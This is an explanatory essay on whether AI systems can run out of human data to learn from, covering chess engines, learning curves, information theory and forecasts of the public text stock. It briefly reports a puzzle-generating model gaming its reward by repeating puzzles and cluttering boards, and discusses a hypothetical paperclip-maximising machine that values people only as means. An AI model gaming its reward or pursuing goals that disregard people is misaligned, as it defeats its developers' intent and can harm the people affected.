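# Can AI systems exhaust what people can teach them, and would people still be useful to them afterwards?

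## What would it mean for a machine to have nothing left to learn from people?

Most AI systems now in use get their abilities largely from human data, meaning any record of what people write, say, do or judge that a system can learn from. Examples include books, websites, chess games, medical records and the scores that paid reviewers give to a chatbot's answers. Technical research, economics and philosophy all bear on whether this source has a limit and what use people would be to machines or their owners beyond it.

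Chess programs have already come close to having nothing left to learn from people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of chess but no human games. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After four hours of training it was ahead of Stockfish, then the world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any. During training, AlphaZero also discovered on its own each of the twelve openings most popular among human players online.

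Stockfish has since also stopped using evaluation rules written by people, the last of which its developers removed in Stockfish 16.1. The network in Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, the program is stronger than any human even on old hardware. It is hard to see what another game between two people could teach it about winning. The developers still take the positions on which they test changes from human games on Lichess, a free chess site, but only to add variety to the tests.

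Yet such an engine outputs a move and a number, and neither indicates whether the user would enjoy the position. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*. They rewarded a model for positions with a single winning move that a shallow engine search misses and a deep one finds. The model earned the reward in ways players would not appreciate, by repeating one puzzle, crowding the board with surplus pieces, or giving the defender pointless checks that slow an engine down. Filters helped, but the researchers still had experienced players choose puzzles for a final booklet from the best-scoring candidates.

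Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of several sources on a scale from 0 to 3. The booklet averaged 2.56 for fun, compared with 2.22 for puzzles from chess books and 1.96 for puzzles that the software had selected without human help. The sample is small, and the booklet drew on several generating methods, so human selection may not explain the whole gap. Feng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that human experts have to remain the arbiters of creativity, even though the engine would beat any of them at chess.

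### Teacher, subject and principal

People play three roles in relation to AI systems. A *teacher* is a source of knowledge about the world. Grandmasters were teachers in this sense when programmers wrote their rules of thumb into early chess engines, but chess engines no longer need that teaching.

A *subject* is a part of the world that a system has to model. Chess engines are usually built to find the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) instead set out to predict the move a human would make, which strong engines do badly. Limiting Stockfish to a shallower search makes it easier to beat, but its moves don't become more human. The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones, but every version was less accurate than Maia, a network that learned from human games. Its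 successor, *Maia-2* (2024), used 169 million such games. A clumsy game between two amateurs is good evidence of how amateurs play, even if it can't help an engine learn to win.

A *principal* is the party whose wishes a system exists to serve, such as the player who asks for a puzzle. Being a principal is different from being a subject, though the two are easy to confuse because what a person enjoys is also a fact about that person. Someone who enjoys easy puzzles may ask for hard ones to improve, so even a perfect forecast of her enjoyment would not settle which kind to give her. Principals also want different things from one another. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, sent the booklet to three well-known chess authors, who all admired one puzzle but otherwise rarely agreed. Matthew Sadler wanted positions that could arise from sensible play by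 both sides. Amatzia Avni wanted a surprising first move and a solution that was neither obvious nor frustratingly hard to find.

How soon a system exhausts any of these sources depends on both the *stock*, the human data that already exists, and the *flow*, the data people newly produce each year. In 2020 Lichess held over a billion games, and players were adding more than a million a day. The useful part of a flow can be a small fraction of it. Feng and colleagues estimated that Lichess extracts about a million puzzles a year from its players' games, of which about 20,000 were counter-intuitive enough for their purpose. A system could work through the entire stock and still learn from the flow, if only because people change.

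### How systems learn from people

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce what people did or wrote in the same situation. The puzzle generator began this way. Veeriah and colleagues wrote out about four million Lichess puzzles as strings of characters and trained a network to predict each character from the ones before it. The network can then generate new puzzles one character at a time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text by the same method on a far larger scale. Systems can learn similarly from demonstrations, in which a person shows how to answer a question or operate a tool, and training makes the system more likely to take the same steps.

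An AI system that imitates examples can fall well short of them. Only 0.22% of the chess positions generated by Feng and colleagues' imitator had a solution that was both unique and counter-intuitive, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles it imitated, though Lichess had already screened those puzzles for uniqueness.

People can also judge instead of demonstrating. A system produces several answers, human raters mark the ones they prefer, and developers use those marks as a score to train towards. Since it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, ratings can carry a system beyond what its raters could produce themselves. A few judgements can go a long way, too. Feng and colleagues set the weights of their counter-intuitiveness score using 84 positions that they had sorted by hand. On 41 others the score reached an average precision of 0.74, where 1 means that every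 good example ranks above every bad one. (They also chose the winning formula on those 41, which flatters the figure a little.)

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that relying on human ratings limits what a system can learn. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They object that raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, as when an expert marks a cake recipe that nobody has baked. A system trained on such ratings cannot discover a better method that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton propose scoring actions by their consequences instead, for example by baking the cake and asking the person who eats it how it tastes.

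*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on a score for results. It needs the score, but it does not necessarily need an example. (Systems that train on human ratings use it as well, with the raters supplying the score.) In AlphaZero's case the network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. A search then looks ahead from that position and returns improved move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules fix the outcome $z$ at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to reduce

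$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The squared difference penalises wrong forecasts, the logarithm penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the remaining term keeps the parameters small. The formula uses no human games. This is self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Maia adapts the same design but, in effect, replaces $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ with the move a person actually made, which is enough to make the system predict human moves instead of trying to win.

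Many systems combine these methods. Feng and colleagues added reinforcement learning to their imitator and raised its yield from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the yield of the puzzles from human games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. Silver and Sutton report that it then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, which can verify a proof without a person checking it.

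This approach suits chess and formal proof unusually well because a machine can check the result. Self-play also teaches only narrow skills. AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Human text covers nearly everything, at least thinly, and Silver and Sutton themselves say the field turned to it for that breadth. They expect measurements from the wider world, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels, to serve as scores too. But somebody has to decide which measurements matter, and in their proposal users set the goal and report how satisfied they are with the outcome. People would therefore still direct the system, though they would do much less of the teaching.

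### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says AI will soon have nothing left to learn from people may mean that new text will run out, that more data will stop improving the system, that the system will surpass its teachers, or that people will stop being useful. Each of these could happen without the next.

SAP's *genai running on empty* reports that the research group Epoch AI now expects the stock of written text to run out in 2028 at the earliest. Such a shortage worries developers because more text would still help them. The puzzle researchers had the same problem on a small scale. They called the yearly flow of suitable puzzles too small for AI purposes, which implies that more puzzles would have been welcome.

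More data can also stop helping a learner that is no better than its teachers. Silver and Sutton imagine a system that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago and so explained physical events by spirits. More texts from the same period would have reinforced that explanation. Getting from there to Newton's physics took a different kind of data, which came from experiments. The example is imaginary, but the same reasoning applies to any system trained only to match its source, because once the match is exact, further examples give it no errors to correct.

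Surpassing people doesn't make them useless either. The Stockfish project still asks volunteers for computer time and programmers for code, and it credits a large community effort with the new way of representing threats in version 18. Playing chess better than anyone is a different skill from improving a chess program. This is limited evidence about the future, because the example depends on the engine being narrow. A *superintelligence*, an AI system far better than the best people at nearly every mental task, would presumably be the better programmer too, so any remaining use for people would have to come from somewhere else.

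The later claims do not imply the earlier ones either. Chess engines surpassed people without any shortage of human games, and by 2019 people were playing over a billion a year online. An employer may also replace a worker with a program that does the job worse but costs a tenth as much, so people can stop being useful for a job before any machine surpasses them at it.

### Useful to whom?

The claim that people stop being useful is incomplete until someone specifies who or what they are useful to. People can be useful to an AI system's *owners*, as the players who picked puzzles for the booklet were useful to the researchers. They can also be useful to the system's *own goals*, meaning the outcomes its behaviour works towards, whatever its owners intended. AlphaZero is trained to win, and people contribute nothing to that. An assistant whose reward depends on a diner's report on a cake does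 need people, at least as long as it can't get the reward any other way.

Both are cases of *instrumental value*, which is worth as a means to something else. *Final value* is worth for its own sake. On the common view that persons have final value, someone with nothing left to teach a machine has lost none of it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mention enjoyment among the reasons people carry on with activities at which machines beat them, and people don't take up chess to be useful to chess engines. But people's final value does not by itself make an AI system respect it. Silver and Sutton cite a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the example of a machine that pursues paperclips until it has consumed the Earth's resources. People would matter to such a machine only while they helped it make paperclips or could get in its way. Silver and Sutton suggest revising the reward at the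 first signs of human concern, but they concede that this guarantees nothing.

Different fields have studied different parts of the problem. Machine-learning researchers have mostly asked about people as teachers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data" in 2024, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, and Sidley raised the question for newspaper readers in *AI — what happens when there is nothing left to learn?* Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to do without human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. That is an investor's announcement, not independent evidence that the plan will work. Economists have asked what an hour of human work would earn if a machine could do the same work for less. Writers on the long-term future, including Bostrom, have asked what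 a superintelligence would do with people whose help it did not need.

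## Is there a limit to the information in human behaviour?

The usual measure of information comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 defined it by how surprising an event is. An event with probability $p$ conveys $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so unlikely events convey more than likely ones. *Entropy* is the average over everything that might happen:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} .$$

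A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because an observer who expects heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of bits anyone needs to write the results down.

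*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once the observer knows another. Suppose a coin repeats its previous result 90% of the time. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, so someone who sees a single toss learns 1 bit, but someone who also saw the toss before it learns only 0.47 bits on average. The amount of information in a person's behaviour likewise depends on what the observer already knows about that person and everyone else.

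Shannon used the same idea to estimate the entropy of written English. He asked people to guess the next character of a text from the characters before it, and concluded that the uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters. Large language models are trained on almost the same task. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four such models much longer passages and calculated the average number of bits each would need to encode what came next. This average can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, so it is an upper bound. On ordinary web pages, the average was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters. Poems were harder to predict, and their average seemed to level off.

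The entropy of English therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the reader has already seen, so there is no single figure for a model to reach. The uncertainty per character might even shrink towards zero in an endless text, though in these tests it fell far more slowly than shorter passages had suggested.

### Learning curves

A model that is still learning makes larger errors than the entropy alone would explain. A *learning curve* describes how the error falls as the training data grows. For a model large enough that its size is no obstacle, a common formula is

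$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $L$ is the model's average error in predicting each new token. $E$ is the *irreducible error*, the part of $L$ that remains however much data and computing the model has. The other term is the reducible error, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks.

The best-known estimates come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a DeepMind model named Chinchilla. They trained many smaller models, recorded the final errors and found $E = 1.69$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, together with a separate term for model size. With that exponent, doubling the data multiplies the reducible error by

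$$2^{-0.28} \approx 0.82 ,$$

which removes about 18% of it. The next doubling removes 18% of what is left but takes twice as many new tokens. Halving the reducible error takes about 12 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much. The curve never quite reaches $E$, so on this formula more text always helps a little. A developer would stop when the improvement was no longer worth the cost.

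Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. For a model of that size the formula gives an error of about 1.9, and unlimited text of the same kind would have lowered it only to about 1.8. This looks close to exhaustion, but small differences in error can accompany large differences in ability. On one collection of web pages Chinchilla's error was only 3.5% lower than that of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Yet it answered 67.6% of questions correctly on a broad test of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. (Chinchilla had seen four times as much text, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of the test pages may have been among it.)

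These figures are now out of date. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. More importantly, nobody can observe $E$ directly. Researchers infer it by extending a curve far beyond their data, and the result is sensitive to how they do so. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points from the original experiments and got a significantly different answer. Its values for $B$ and the model-size term matched the originals within the margin of error, so the disagreement comes from $E$ and $\beta$.

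Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that this problem is general. They took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the computing needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further one extends it.

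Chinchilla's practical advice, to increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion, does not depend on $E$ in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that advice from the fact that the two exponents are nearly equal, and $E$ drops out of the calculation. A developer can therefore use the curve to plan a training run without knowing where it levels off, but the curve is much weaker evidence about how much models can still learn from human text.

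### Why a floor on prediction is not a floor on knowledge

Even if we knew $E$ exactly, it would only limit how well text can be predicted from the text before it. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning numbers of a lottery. Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits on each random digit, and no knowledge of history or physics would reduce that. The digits raise $E$, but they don't stop the predictor from learning other things.

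A learner can also have sources other than text. If a doctor's note says that a patient's temperature was 38.4 degrees, a reader who has seen only the preceding sentences has to guess the last digit, while someone holding the thermometer can read it. The reader's error is irreducible only with respect to those sentences, and a system with its own instruments can find out things they leave open.

Reaching $E$ also would not mean knowing everything about the world. A perfect predictor of human text would have to assign the right probabilities to spelling mistakes, false rumours and horoscopes, and it could do so without learning facts that had left no trace in anyone's writing.

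Text can still contain evidence for things that its writer never worked out. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. A reader who can predict the name must have solved the case from the clues, but the novelist may have chosen the criminal first and then planted the clues.

The researchers tested the idea with a program that produced sequences of eight symbols. The probability of each symbol depended on the one before it, and the model was shown only some of those probabilities. The model matched the best score theoretically possible, which required inferring the missing probabilities from the sequence. The program that wrote the sequences never made this inference, because it had all the probabilities from the start.

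### How much do people produce in a year?

Text is only a small part of what people do. To estimate how much information all human behaviour produces, we need to know how quickly one person produces it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found a typical rate of about 10 bits a second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). This rate counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. For a typist, it depends on how many characters she types each second and how unpredictable they are. Hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text is the same.

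If 8 billion people each produce 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, the yearly total is

$$8\times10^{9} \times 10 \times 57{,}600 \times 365 \approx 1.7\times10^{18}\ \text{bits}.$$

A common estimate of the stock of public text is 300 trillion tokens, or $9\times10^{14}$ bits at 3 bits per token. A year of human behaviour would then contain some 2,000 times as much information, or the equivalent of the entire stock about every five hours.

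The figure of 3 bits per token is reasonable for a rough estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues' $E$ is about 2.4 bits when converted from natural logarithms, and the total error their formula gives for Chinchilla is about 2.8 bits. The assumption that everyone produces 10 bits a second all day is much weaker. The estimate includes newborn babies, and adults are idle for some of their waking hours. But the rate also leaves out behaviour from which a learner may learn a good deal about people. For example, a harder keystroke doesn't change an email, but it may be a sign that the writer is angry.

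The sum also treats people as if they had nothing in common. For a group of $n$ people the correct total is

$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) = H(X_1) + H(X_2\mid X_1) + \dots + H(X_n\mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}) .$$

A learner gains from each person only what it couldn't have predicted from the behaviour of the others. If a thousand pupils type out the same poem, each may produce 10 bits a second, but a learner that has read one copy gains almost nothing from the other 999. Everyday life is also repetitive, though less so: commuters take the same roads, colleagues exchange the same greetings, and most people do roughly the same things from one day to the next. The total that is new to a learner must therefore be far below $10^{18}$ bits, though it is hard to say how far.

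Most of this behaviour also goes unrecorded. Even if a developer recorded all of it, and it taught a model as efficiently as ordinary text does, 2,000 times as much data would still leave about 12% of the reducible error on the 2022 learning curve.

### What an ideal learner could achieve

Even if people keep producing a lot of information, there may be a limit to what can be learned from it. A learner might work out the rules behind people's behaviour, after which only the random part would be unpredictable. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that would do this for any source a computer program could imitate. It considers every program whose output begins with the data so far, and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. New observations eliminate the programs that contradict them.

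Solomonoff proved fourteen years later that the total error of this predictor is finite. Suppose that a source produces zeros and ones, and that at step $t$ the true probability of a 1 is $\mu_t$ while the predictor gives it probability $\xi_t$. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result in a form equivalent to

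$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\!\left[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\right] < \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) .$$

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the right-hand side is about 347. A probability that is off by 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01, so a predictor would be that far off on fewer than 35,000 steps on average, even if the sequence went on forever. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that if the total error is finite, the errors still to come must eventually be small.

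Solomonoff's ideal predictor can still guess wrong infinitely often, since nobody can reliably predict a fair coin. But Hutter showed that it makes few more mistakes than one given the true probabilities. For the same 1,000-bit source, and ignoring a small constant, if the informed predictor made a million mistakes, Solomonoff's would make at most about 38,000 more, or 4%. If the informed predictor made ten billion mistakes, the excess would be below 0.04%.

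*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that these bounds apply to any computable source. If some program, together with chance, could reproduce everything people do, an ideal observer would eventually have nothing left to learn about them except the outcomes of the chance events. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a program exists, which is a question about physics and human nature. The program would also have to contain whatever makes each person different, which might make $K(\mu)$ so large that the bound has no practical meaning.

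The theorem also ignores how much computation prediction requires. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, because the calculation covers all possible programs, including some that never finish. Hutter points out that a machine can only approximate it.

If a source changes according to a fixed rule, as the seasons do, the rule is part of the program and the bound still holds. But if new rules keep appearing that the past doesn't determine, the shortest program that describes the source gets longer with each change. The error over any given period is still bounded, but the total error over all time may not be.

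### What a learner with limited computing can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for learners that can't compute everything. They call it *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, and it stands for the amount of structure that a learner with a given computing budget can find in a dataset. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they select the program $P$ that minimises

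$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right] .$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data $X$ with the program's help. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the epiplexity, $S_T(X)$, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, which is whatever still looks random to a learner with that budget.

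A list of fair coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can specify that every outcome is equally likely. An encrypted message also looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key, even if the original is an orderly letter. A learner with more computing power could in principle break the code and recover the letter. The division between structure and noise therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

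One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updated every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states, and a language model had to predict the row after 48 updates. One rule produced such regular patterns that the model soon had nothing left to learn. The model made no progress on another. A third rule produced partly predictable patterns, and the model kept improving as it trained. Only the third rule's data had high epiplexity, even though all three rules are equally simple to write down.

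Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate the two quantities. Their simpler method measures the area between a model's error curve during training and its final error. The error stays flat on random data and drops at once to its final level on very simple data, so the area is small in both cases. A long, gradual decline produces a large area, which suggests the model has learned a lot of structure.

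The simpler method isn't rigorous. A stricter version trains a student network on examples that a teacher network generates. At each step the researchers calculate how many bits it would take to convey the teacher's example to someone who already had the student. The sum is the length of a recipe for rebuilding the student. This version typically takes 2 to 10 times longer and gives figures several times smaller, but both methods rank datasets by richness in mostly the same order.

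With models of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games from Lichess and then small images. In all three, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact shade of individual pixels. If human behaviour resembles these datasets, most of the information in it would be useless to a learner even after removing all the repetition.

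A model can learn more from the same data when it is trained with more computing. Finzi and colleagues trained models on Lichess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but guessing the moves from the position requires a better understanding of chess. The two formats had similar epiplexity when the models had little computing. With more computing, the harder format had higher epiplexity, and a model trained on it was also better at judging which player had the advantage in a position. The researchers expect epiplexity to keep rising with computing for most natural data, but they found an exception in the partly predictable cells. Given enough computing, the model seems to have discovered the simple rule behind those cells, which made its collection of shortcuts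 unnecessary.

Unlimited computing would still not draw unlimited structure from a fixed dataset. If the learning curve has the form given earlier, Finzi and colleagues show that the epiplexity of a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens approaches

$$S_\infty(X) = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{\,1-\beta} ,$$

where $D_0$ is a constant for that kind of data. With $\beta = 0.28$, doubling the dataset raises this ceiling by about 65%. The formula inherits all the uncertainty in $\beta$, and epiplexity measures how much structure a learner acquires without regard to whether it is useful. The result nevertheless explains how a developer can run out of new text and still have more to learn from the old.

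### Can the world outrun any learner?

Both Solomonoff's bound and the ceiling on epiplexity apply to a source whose rules stay the same, but people's habits, prices and slang keep changing. A complete model of how people behaved in 2019 would have made bad predictions about 2020. People also change their behaviour in response to AI systems. For example, they may stop writing their own letters soon after a system learns how they write them.

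Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further in what they call the *big world hypothesis*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports their view that a learner is often orders of magnitude smaller than the environment it has to make decisions in. They expect this to remain true even as computers grow exponentially more powerful. Such a learner can't store a complete solution, so it has to keep a rough one, update it continually and decide what to forget. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two have founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that learn in this way, so they also have a commercial interest in the hypothesis.

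Part of the argument is hard to dispute. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a system inside the world would have to include itself in any complete model of the world, so its model of itself would have to be as big as the whole system. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also places the agent inside the world, and uses this to make the big world hypothesis precise. The agent is part of the environment's machinery, which guarantees that the environment has more capacity than the agent.

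But this rules out only a perfect model of everything. People are a small part of the world, and a machine that is tiny compared with the Earth could still have ample capacity to predict what a shopper will buy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, which holds that capable models converge on a common picture of reality. If that is right, a good enough model might cope with new situations without constantly relearning.

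In the theoretical paper *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a learner with limited memory must work out which of many possible states the world is in. If its memory grows faster than the complexity of the problem, its losses shrink towards zero. Otherwise, it ends up effectively ignoring almost all the possible states, however large its memory becomes. This suggests that the answer for human data depends on whether computing grows faster than the variety of what people do. Computing has grown very quickly, but AI systems also give people new things to do, so the outcome isn't obvious.

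Even if the world always held more than AI systems could learn, people would not necessarily remain useful as teachers. A system can measure a change in the weather with a thermometer, without human help. But when people change, it has to learn about the change from them in some way, even if only by observing what they buy.

A stored collection of human data therefore has a limit, and a system with enough computing power could come arbitrarily close to it. Chance also limits how accurately anyone can predict people (researchers call the best achievable score a noise ceiling). But the flow of new data has no fixed total as long as people keep changing in ways their past doesn't determine. Its value to a system that already models people well could still become very small. Even perfect predictions of behaviour might not reveal what people want, since different wishes can lead to the same behaviour.

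## How much of what people can teach has already been used?

Developers have drawn on public text more than any other kind of human data, and it is also the easiest kind to measure. In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens. They projected that developers would be training models on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

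### How Epoch counted the text

Villalobos and colleagues began with the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at 250 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the raw total is roughly

$$\frac{250\times10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens}.$$

Because all three inputs are uncertain, the researchers ran the calculation with values drawn at random from the plausible range of each. The median result was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be anywhere between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

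The researchers assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on, based on experiments in which models did better after developers filtered their text. They also thought that training on the same text repeatedly could be as useful as training on up to five times as much text. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and three or four times that is 300 to 400 trillion. The headline figure therefore counts each good page several times, and only about 100 trillion of its tokens are distinct text. Epoch AI gives the adjusted stock a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

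The forecast also depends on how fast training sets grow. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been multiplying by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a 40-fold increase, to 400 trillion, takes a little over four years. The researchers gave equal weight to a second projection, based on how much computing developers could afford. The median date is 2028. SAP's article treats 2028 as the earliest possible date, but Epoch's range begins in 2026. New web pages hardly affect the date, because the researchers expect them to add at most 10% a year.

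Developers would use up the stock of text sooner by *overtraining*, which means training a small model on more text than is optimal for its size. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company whose model will answer millions of questions may choose a higher ratio. Five times the usual ratio takes about 2.2 times as much text for the same amount of computing, and if every developer adopted it, the stock would be fully used by 2027. At 100 times the usual ratio, it would have been fully used by 2025. The larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained at about ten times the usual ratio.

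Published figures don't suggest that anyone ran out of good public text in 2025. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, hardly more than the 15 trillion that Meta had used for Llama 3 the year before. If all of Kimi K2's tokens were distinct, they would be about 15% of the good public text. Epoch AI's tracker puts the largest datasets at tens of trillions of words, growing by a factor of 3.7 a year, which is faster than the forecast assumed. But the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not report the size of their datasets, so nobody outside those companies can say how much of the text the leading models have used.

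Epoch has revised its forecast once. In 2022 it predicted that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024, based on an estimated stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform books and scientific papers as training data, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that developers could train models on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five. Most of the increase came from better use of existing text. Epoch has not announced a second revision, and its page still showed the June 2024 figures in May 2026.

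### Reading the same text again

How long the stock lasts thus depends partly on how much a model gains from a second or tenth reading. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a text were nearly as good as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, have since measured the value of a repeated token directly. Suppose a model reads $U$ distinct tokens $R$ times and ends up as good as a model of the same size that read $U_{\text{eq}}$ distinct tokens once. The average value of each repeated token, compared with a fresh one, is

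$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{RU - U} .$$

For example, if two passes over a billion tokens are as good as one pass over 1.9 billion, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In the experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to 0.5 after four or five passes when models were trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes when they were trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

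By the same formula, if each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, five passes through a text are worth as much as one pass through three times as much text, and ten passes are worth as much as one pass through 5.5 times as much. Epoch's multiplier therefore looks about right, although the models in this part of the study had at most 361 million parameters. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than going through the whole text each time.

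Too many passes do harm, because the model starts to memorise its text instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the usual learning curve. Its simplest form is

$$P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the size of the model doubles the damage from the same repetition. A more detailed version of the formula, which fits the results better, makes each extra pass cost more than the one before.

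The researchers then tested their formula's advice with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing. The ordinary curve, which treats repeated tokens as fresh ones, recommended a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 on new text, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

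Repetition may help a trillion-parameter model with a correspondingly large dataset more than experiments on this scale suggest. In a simplified mathematical setting, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that larger datasets can be repeated more times before the benefit levels off. That number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from a million examples to a billion raises it by about half.

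Developers can also use more computing on each pass. This matters because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing that developers use for this stage of training grows fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing. Adding passes and parameters eventually made the results worse. Penalising large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual helped, because it discourages memorising. Training several models independently and averaging their predictions also helped, perhaps because each model picks up different patterns.

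The researchers estimated that, with both changes, unlimited computing would get as much from the 200 million tokens as the ordinary method could from 5.17 times as many. The ordinary method already used repeated passes, so this gain is additional. The estimate is extrapolated from small models. A single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so part of the gain doesn't require running enormous models.

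Other model designs may learn even more from the same data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion language models, which are trained to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, learn substantially more from each distinct token.

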